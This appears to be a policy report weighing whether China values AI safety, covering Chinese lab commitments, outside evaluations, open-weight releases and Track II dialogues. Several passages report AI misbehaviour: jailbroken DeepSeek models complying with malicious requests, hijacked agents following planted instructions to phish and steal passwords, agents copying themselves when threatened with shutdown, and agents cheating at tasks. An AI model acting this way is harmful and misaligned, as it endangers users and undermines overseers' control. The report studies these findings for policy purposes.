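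However, Beijing's refusals of the H200 may understate how much it values American chips. The H200 is well behind Nvidia's best, and until recently Chinese companies could rent better chips in foreign data centres. Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department closed that route in November 2026. If Beijing now releases the chips in Hong Kong, it probably values relief from the controls more than its earlier refusals suggested. If it leaves them there even though Chinese companies can no longer rent better ones, Goldstein and Salib's plan to trade throttling for pacing will look much weaker.

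### Military programmes

At the Party congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat capabilities. The armed forces' purchases suggest they took this seriously. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 suppliers, including many private companies and universities alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers.

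Military buyers also want American chips. A university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist, according to procurement records cited in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

Nobody outside China knows how much the Chinese military spends on AI in total. An earlier CSET study, based on contracts from 2020, estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year, roughly comparable to the Pentagon's AI spending at the time. That figure is old, and public contract notices leave out secret work.

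The American military is buying AI too, so these programmes are weak evidence about whether China would accept limits on frontier models. Much military AI, such as software that steers a drone or picks out a ship in a satellite image, can run on models far too small for such limits to cover. A bigger obstacle to limits is the mixture of suppliers, because a foreign inspector checking a large training run at a company or university that serves both civilian customers and the armed forces might also see military work.

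## Safety commitments and research at Chinese labs and institutes

Chinese law sets almost no limits on what a laboratory may build, so most of what Chinese companies do about catastrophic AI risk is voluntary. Many have made promises similar to those of American companies, and Chinese scientists are publishing more safety research. But outside testers have often found Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones.

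### What the companies promised

Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese firm among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. According to MLex (2025), the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess their models' risks and when they might not deploy a model. The frameworks were due in February 2025. Z.ai still had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

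Z.ai came closer in November 2026, when three of its staff and five from Concordia AI wrote guidance for any developer planning to release a powerful open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes when developers should delay or suspend such a release, but Z.ai does not promise in it to hold back any of its own models.

A larger group of seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China drew them up. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the wording strikingly similar to that of the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to attack their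 own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up teams responsible for safety. The alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) also cover data protection and safety research, but they omit the most demanding element of the Seoul commitments, a promise to say when a model would be too dangerous to deploy.

In July 2025 DeepSeek and other large signatories gave their own accounts of how they had carried out the commitments, but little evidence about particular models has followed. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results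 available by launch.

That count is harsh in that it includes models from before any company had signed a commitment. The companies may also have run tests privately, but one of their commitments was to be open about their models.

Publishing a framework would not prove much either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some cited their competitors. Since American companies published frameworks and later loosened them, Z.ai's missing framework is weak evidence of bad faith.

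### Red lines and yellow lines

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia, published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and later released version 2.0. The framework is the most developed Chinese counterpart to those of Western companies. It grew out of a principle the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees.

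The framework's red lines mark outcomes that nobody should accept, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. Its yellow lines give early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed basic testing for models below the yellow line and much stricter checks for those above it, and presented the idea as a complement to Anthropic's scaling policy.

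Assessors place a model in one of three zones by considering together where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. Developers can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation, and a red-zone model calls for restrictions on deployment or even on development.

The same ability can fall into different zones. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can ban a user who tries to write malicious software. It can't do this once people can download the model, so Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability. Their fourth consideration is how well society could withstand the harm, so a country with good cyber defences could tolerate a more capable model.

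They recommend an overall judgment rather than a separate test for each consideration. This is sensible for a company facing an unfamiliar risk, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty, because two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a dishonest one could always find a reason to choose the green zone.

The laboratory tested its method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even a yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research that escapes human control. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation because they were good at persuading people. The exercise therefore could not show whether a Chinese laboratory would stop work on a model that crossed a red line.

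### What Chinese safety researchers study

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months to spring 2024. Eleven research groups wrote a large share of them. The next edition counted an average of about 26 a month for the year to May 2025.

These counts depend on which papers Concordia's staff class as frontier safety. The counts include work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. Concordia promotes AI safety in China, so it has some interest in showing that the field is growing. The counts also do not show whether companies use the results. Still, scientists choose their own topics to some extent, and the rise suggests that Chinese universities and state institutes regard the subject as legitimate.

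Several groups have studied whether AI systems can copy themselves, an ability that would make a rogue system harder to shut down. In March 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published tests of 32 AI systems. They gave each model simple software for controlling a computer and told it to create a running copy of itself without human help. Eleven systems succeeded, some using models small enough to run on a personal computer. The tests measured whether the models could copy themselves when told to, and don't show whether they would try to do so unprompted.

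Later that year, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Boxuan Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether agents were inclined to copy themselves. They tested agents built on 21 models in realistic settings, such as keeping an online service running or facing the threat of being switched off, and measured whether the agents made more copies of themselves than the job required. More than half scored above 0.5 on the researchers' risk scale, the safety limit they had set. AI Safety in China lists work on measuring agents' self-replication among the Chinese safety papers of that autumn.

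A team at Peking University led by Yaodong Yang studied why safety training is easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, the researchers trained models to behave well and then trained them again on a small amount of bad material. The models quickly reverted towards what they had learned in their original training, and larger models did so faster. This is a problem for developers who publish a model's weights and rely on its safety training, as most leading Chinese companies do.

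Western researchers study the same problems. The papers are only mild evidence for belief (b), that China values safety for its own sake, because funding research on a danger costs a government little. They matter more for a possible deal, because if the two governments negotiated over loss of control, Beijing could consult scientists who had measured parts of the problem themselves and would not have to rely on American claims.

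### An association in place of an institute

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American government bodies that test frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The association is a network of existing organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, and it represents China at international meetings more than it tests models.

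Its influence at home is uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions, while the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth. Carnegie suggested the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of its influence. The association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that it remained unclear how anyone would carry out the safety proposals in the action plan released at the conference.

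Other Chinese bodies do much of the work that safety institutes do in other countries. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutes had published tests for frontier risks. CAICT runs rounds of assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes its 2026 invitation for companies to register.

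These institutes do not all think loss of control is urgent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in a long report on AI safety but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Chinese regulators named loss of control a core risk in September 2026, so the think tank may have changed its mind since.

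American negotiators looking for a technical counterpart might do better with the people who write China's standards. Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, chairs a national group on AI safety standards, and one of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

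Zhou's proposal is somewhat relevant to belief (a), that China would accept limits the other side can check. Under mutual recognition, Washington would accept results from Chinese testers and Beijing would accept results from American ones. That might work for ordinary product safety, but a government that suspected the other of hiding a dangerous model would want to send its own testers, which Zhou did not offer.

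### What outside testers found

The most quoted test of a Chinese model comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

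CAISI had a stake in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and its job under Trump's AI Action Plan includes evaluating Chinese models to help secure American leadership. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the findings, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

However, DeepSeek's own tests also indicate that R1 was easy to misuse, so that conclusion does not depend on trusting the American government. The company published the tests with a paper on the original R1 in *Nature*, also in September 2025. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. A filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service brought the figure below one in ten, but people who download the model do not get the filter. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o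 from 2024. Its test questions differed from CAISI's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Safeguards on Chinese models can improve. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that newer model more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. It refused most of a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, which testers set without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

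CAISI's willingness to credit a Chinese company makes its criticisms more believable. Its comparison still favors American companies in one respect. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users encounter, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its service. This fairly tests what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, but it is a less fair test of how much care Z.ai takes with its customers.

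The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. It asked seven experts, one of them the Beijing scientist Yi Zeng, to judge evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Some of their grades were:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
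| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms, where the experts relied heavily on tests of the models. Both Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and depends mostly on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai answered its questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

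The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit that development for now. This indicator counts against nearly every developer, American or Chinese, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between American and Chinese grades. The institute also did not grade Moonshot, which has since built the strongest Chinese open-weight model.

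A tracker from the American security company Gray Swan suggests that nationality may matter less than how a company releases its models. In December 2026 it reported large differences in how safely models behave as agents. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst. But on one measure, how often agents cheat at their tasks, the two worst were American models that cannot be downloaded, Grok 4.7 (51 percent of runs) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (63 percent). Gray Swan sells protection against such failures, which gives it a reason to publicise them but no obvious reason to favor either country.

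### Models that nobody can recall

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while American companies mostly keep theirs private. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can no longer fix a flaw for everyone or withdraw the model, as it could with a private one, and it cannot see what people do with their copies. Someone with modest skills can remove a model's refusals and share the altered version. Tse and colleagues cite work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke some of the best available methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

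Open weights also have safety benefits. Researchers can study the model's internals, and defenders can run it on their own systems to find flaws before attackers do. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for permission. In that respect, outsiders can check a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than a private American one, though only after its release, when it is too late to stop its spread.

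How dangerous this is depends on how good the models are. In July 2026, British and American government testers scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2 percent overall for hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But Moonshot's next model, released in October, matched a leading American model from June on three new simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model could complete the hardest network.

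Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the clearest case of a Chinese company giving up some ability for the sake of safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. This also made the model less useful to customers who wanted to find flaws in their own software. These are Moonshot's figures, and the company gains from looking responsible. The cut was also small compared with the improvement over the previous model, which had scored only 33 percent on the same test, and the British results show how much hacking ability was left.

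The method, filtering the model's original training data, was at least well chosen. Tse and colleagues regard it as one of the most durable protections for open weights, because nobody can recover knowledge that a model never had. Users can still give the model the missing information or let it search for it. Moonshot published the weights less than two weeks after launching the model.

Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 and released it in stages. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging the release gives defenders time to prepare, though criminals eventually get the same model.

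American and Chinese writers disagree about why the companies publish their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls it a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and money, and compares it to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a more improvised beginning, in which Chinese laboratories rushed to catch up after ChatGPT appeared and many started by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

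Both accounts can be right about different years. Companies may have chosen open weights to catch up and win users, and the state may later have come to like the results. Beijing could have stopped the releases in either case. Tech Policy Press infers from its inaction that officials did not regard publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This suggests that up to the summer of 2026 the leadership either thought the danger was small or thought the influence was worth the risk.

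### Why practice lags behind the promises

Indifference to safety would explain the missing frameworks and unpublished tests, but it fits DeepSeek's early models better than more recent behaviour. An indifferent company would not have delayed GLM-5.3 or cut a model's hacking score unless pressed to. ByteDance also set up a new safety department in autumn 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, though a department can exist mainly for show.

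A shortage of chips is a popular excuse for gaps in safety work, but it explains only some of them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole industry organising itself around scarce computing power. Some safety work does need a lot of it, such as running a second model to screen every request, or repeating a long training run with cleaner data. But putting a few hundred dangerous questions to a finished model takes very little, and publishing the answers takes almost none. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025 and still produced a model with better safeguards than those of its Chinese rivals. A lack of chips therefore cannot explain why companies released more than 800 models without any safety disclosure.

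Commercial pressure explains more. Dozens of Chinese firms compete for the same users, and a lab that waits two months for safety tests may lose them to a rival's free model. American companies face the same pressure. xAI also received an F, and the leading companies weakened their pledges with competitors in mind. If competition is the main cause, a rule that applied equally to every Chinese company would help, and many of them might privately welcome one.

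Chinese companies also have different priorities because their government does. The security assessment that a chatbot must pass before its public release covers political content but not loss of control, and the companies have focused on what the assessment covers. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models helped with most malicious requests while repeating inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The experts who graded Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek complained that deferring entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

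This last explanation fits the evidence best, though competition fits almost as well. It explains why companies are careful about political content but careless about hacking, which neither indifference nor a lack of chips can explain. If it is right, Chinese practice should improve within a year or so of Beijing requiring tests for dangerous abilities, since the companies have shown that they can meet detailed requirements. If practice stayed poor under such a rule, indifference would look more likely.

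A good survey of researchers at Chinese companies would help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published one. Much of the evidence about their private views comes from visitors. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast describes two weeks there in July 2026, when he attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing and talked to researchers and company leaders. He came away arguing against the American habit of ending debates with "but China". People who go to safety events mostly meet people who care about safety, so his impressions cannot show how common such views are.

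### From laboratories to the state

A Chinese laboratory's approach to safety is not evidence of the government's position. Xi did not choose R1's safeguards, and the scientists in Shanghai cannot commit the Standing Committee to a red line. Hawks sometimes confuse the two when they cite DeepSeek's 94 percent as a sign that China does not care about safety, and conciliatory writers do the same when they cite the Shanghai framework as a sign that it does.

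Some laboratories are nevertheless closer to the state than others. The Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on public money, and its director helps write national standards, so its framework shows what officials are willing to sponsor and perhaps what they may later require. Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies, so how cautious they are mostly shows what the government has left them free to decide.

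Timing can make even that distinction hard to draw. Moonshot announced its cut in hacking ability on 23 October 2026, a week after the draft export rule, in which officials warned about malicious software. The company must have prepared the training data well before the draft appeared, but it may have known what regulators were thinking. The change would be modest evidence that the state will trade some capability for safety if officials asked for it, but little evidence about Beijing if Moonshot acted alone.

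China's government requires companies to register their chatbots but has not required any of them to publish a test for dangerous abilities. This choice is better evidence about belief (b) than anything the companies have done, and it counts against the belief, at least until the standards that officials described in November 2026 take effect.

For belief (a), the laboratories' conduct mainly helps show whether China could keep a deal. Moonshot has shown that a Chinese company can deliberately remove a dangerous skill from a model, and Z.ai has shown that one can delay a release while outsiders test it. Chinese scientists already sort models by thresholds much like those Western companies use. An agreement would require all of these abilities. We cannot tell from the companies' record whether the Standing Committee would order them to use those abilities under a treaty, or would let foreigners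 watch.

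## What unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western experts have shown

Many of the Chinese scientists who publish on AI safety also meet Western colleagues in Track II dialogues. A think tank, university or charity usually organises these dialogues and chooses the guests, who include former officials and government advisers.

Most of what participants say in these dialogues stays private. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua University centres were among the hosts of a Shanghai workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Participants can therefore brief officials at home on what the other side seems willing to discuss, while outsiders see at most a joint statement and a list of names.

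### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have the fullest public record. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from companies that develop AI.

In Beijing and Venice, the scientists discussed risks on the first day, wrote a statement based on those discussions, and presented it to officials or other policymakers on the second day, according to the organisers' account in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Not all participants sign the statements; Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed among the signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme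 risks*.

| Meeting | What the signatories wanted | Who would do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of powerful models; shutdown of any system that crosses a red line | National regulators and independent auditors |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines; registration of large training runs | National regulators, with international audits of each country's rules |
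| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety from developers | Independent auditors, and perhaps other states later |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Global red lines that can be verified; AI that is safe by design | An international body would coordinate verification |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks | Each leading AI country would test models itself |

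CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text of the first statement, which was signed by nineteen people, four of them from Chinese institutions. The signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They did not propose a way for one state to check on another.

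Thirteen of the people who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from China. They agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
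- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of its AI rules. This would put some outside pressure on Beijing, although the auditors would review regulations, not inspect data centres. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. But expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting doesn't commit officials to anything, and the organisers have an interest in reporting it.

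Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research also signed. The statement put the burden on developers to show that their models would not cross the red lines. Zhang's signature was a poor guide even to his own company's conduct, since more than two years later Zhipu still had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

The scientists discussed verification most fully in Venice. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked governments and philanthropists to fund methods for checking safety claims by developers "and potentially other states". Such methods might eventually let one country confirm that another had declared its large training runs. The scientists mentioned independent audits, software records and devices built into AI chips. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the statement,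 as did scientists from two state-backed laboratories.

That goes further than any of the Chinese speeches and ministry statements since 2023, none of which accepted foreign checks. But the signatories asked for research into verification and left the checking of states for "the future". A government could pay for this research and later refuse to let anyone use the results on its territory.

In Shanghai, the scientists argued that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control, and called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The signatories included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the state research institute behind China's domestic safety commitments. They can't speak for the Standing Committee, but they work much more closely with the people who write Chinese rules than a university professor does.

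The London meeting, held at the Royal Society, dealt with threats that both governments face from criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signatories' warning that groups with very little skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), does not mention states checking each other. The two countries could do most of what it recommends without opening their laboratories to foreigners.

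Some of the London recommendations would nevertheless burden Chinese companies. The scientists wanted a legal agreement to test models with dangerous hacking abilities before release and delay them if necessary. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which most leading Chinese companies release. Yao and Zhang therefore supported limits that would probably restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, which makes their signatures more informative than another general warning about AI.

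### Channels closer to governments

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. They focused on military AI, including how to keep people in control of AI-enabled weapons and how to stop them from worsening a nuclear crisis. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes participants in similar US-China dialogues working through simulated crises. A simulation can show whether two sides would misread each other's moves, which is hard to learn from discussing principles.

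A few Western figures have had more direct access to Chinese leaders. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, discussed AI with Xi in 2023. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, Andrew Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries of these meetings omit which safety risks were discussed. Chen talked about "coordinating development with safety", a stock phrase among Chinese officials. The meetings show that foreign scientists can take their warnings to senior leaders, but not that the leaders were persuaded.

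### Did unofficial talks produce the nuclear statement?

Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI for five years when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a useful test of whether unofficial talks can change what Beijing will agree to.

The timing is consistent with the unofficial talks having helped lead to the agreement. The dialogue began in 2019, Kissinger spoke to Xi in 2023, and the two presidents discussed AI at a meeting later that year. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the agreement followed six months later. Participants in the unofficial talks could have learned early what the other side would object to and told the negotiators.

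But we would see the same order of events if the unofficial talks had made no difference. The United States had already committed to human control of its nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it didn't need to get the idea from a dialogue. At most, the talks helped persuade China, which may have needed little persuading because its leaders already keep tight control of their nuclear weapons and the promise came with no inspections.

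IDAIS is an even less likely source, because its participants did not mention nuclear command in the Ditchley, Beijing or Venice statements. The evidence that the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had an influence is weak, since it consists only of the timing and the shared subject. A Chinese negotiator's account of borrowing from the dialogue, or a draft that the experts had passed to officials, would be much stronger evidence. Neither seems to be public.

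### Where the two countries' documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals, extracted 430 quotations and sorted them by the risk or policy they concerned. They rated the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material showed agreement between the two countries, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different views or emphases.

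| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
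| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

This is encouraging for technical talks but much less so for a treaty. A cap on training runs would limit computing power, and each side would have to disclose information to prove it was complying. Limits on computing power and information disclosure are both in the bottom row. External audits are in the middle row because American documents treat outside auditors as desirable, while Chinese documents mostly treat them as an option for companies that can't do the work themselves.

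China and the United States can name the same risk but worry about different things. Documents from both countries mention chemical weapons or hazardous chemicals, but CAICT's safety tests listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, grouped with gambling and pornography. American officials, by contrast, were asking whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon.

The researchers left out international declarations to see how each country talks to its own people, which makes the results more relevant to belief (b), that China values safety for its own sake. However, much of the American material came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked, and all of it dates from before the summer of 2024. They also settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often two people would sort the same quotation differently.

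Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that governments discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to keep those models away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave computing thresholds and model registration to Track II groups, such as one run by Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding that dialogue is promising. But disclosure and limits on computing power scored low, so that interest probably did not decide the results.

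### Which joint research would give least away?

Governments that want to cooperate on safety may still worry about teaching a rival to build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by whether joint work would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

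| Area of joint work | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival's AI | Reveals secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
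| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank first because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification ranks second because checking how much computing power a company used does not teach anyone to train a better model. But engineers designing a checking device may have to explain how their chips work, and one side could secretly build in a flaw that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

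Joint evaluations are riskier because the methods testers use to draw out everything a model can do may also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Shared infrastructure is riskiest, since a partner could use computers meant for safety research to train a dangerous model.

These ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers, several of whom take part in dialogues with China. The ratings cover only the risks of working together, not the benefits, and a low risk rating does not show that Beijing would agree.

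Joint work on verification is an easy way to test belief (a), that China would accept limits the other side can check. A flat refusal from Beijing would be stronger evidence against (a) than participation would be for it, because a government open to limits would have little reason to stay out, while one that intended to refuse all inspections could still join to look cooperative or to learn how the checks worked. The same reasoning applies to Washington's willingness to accept limits.

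### From the participants to the Politburo

Several Chinese participants have official influence. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. Wei Kai also leads a working group in the industry alliance that drew up China's safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment argues that prominent Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China by taking part in foreign meetings and signing a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

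Similar ideas later appeared in official texts. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, Chinese cybersecurity authorities warned in their safety framework that AI might one day copy itself and gather resources, behaviors that resemble two of the red lines. Xi did not mention loss of control of AI in any known speech until July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists. The specialists doubt that he meant exactly what safety researchers mean by it, because an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before his speech used human control in a broader sense that included preserving people's own judgment.

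It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. The Venice signatories wanted early-warning thresholds below the red lines, with stricter checks for any model that passed them. The yellow lines of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state laboratory, work in the same way, and two of its scientists signed in Venice. Zhou Bowen had proposed yellow lines at a conference in Shanghai two months before the Venice meeting, so the idea may have gone from China to Venice, or both groups may have taken it from the safety policies of American companies.

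The organisers choose the guests, and a Chinese scientist who thinks loss of control is science fiction has little reason to come. The signatures therefore show that some well-placed people in China are worried, but not how many. The worry does seem to extend beyond this circle. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had not spoken publicly about frontier AI risks until that July, when he told the World AI Conference that humans might be unable to predict or control AI in charge of its own training.

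The Chinese state can also stop people from attending. Employees of state institutes and universities usually need permission to meet foreigners, and they know their superiors will read what they sign. This makes their statements less reliable as personal opinions but more useful as evidence of what the state will tolerate. If Beijing regarded any talk of foreign verification as a threat, two CAICT employees would probably not have signed a call for it. But a government with no intention of accepting inspectors might still let them sign, because doing so had no downside and pleased foreign scientists.

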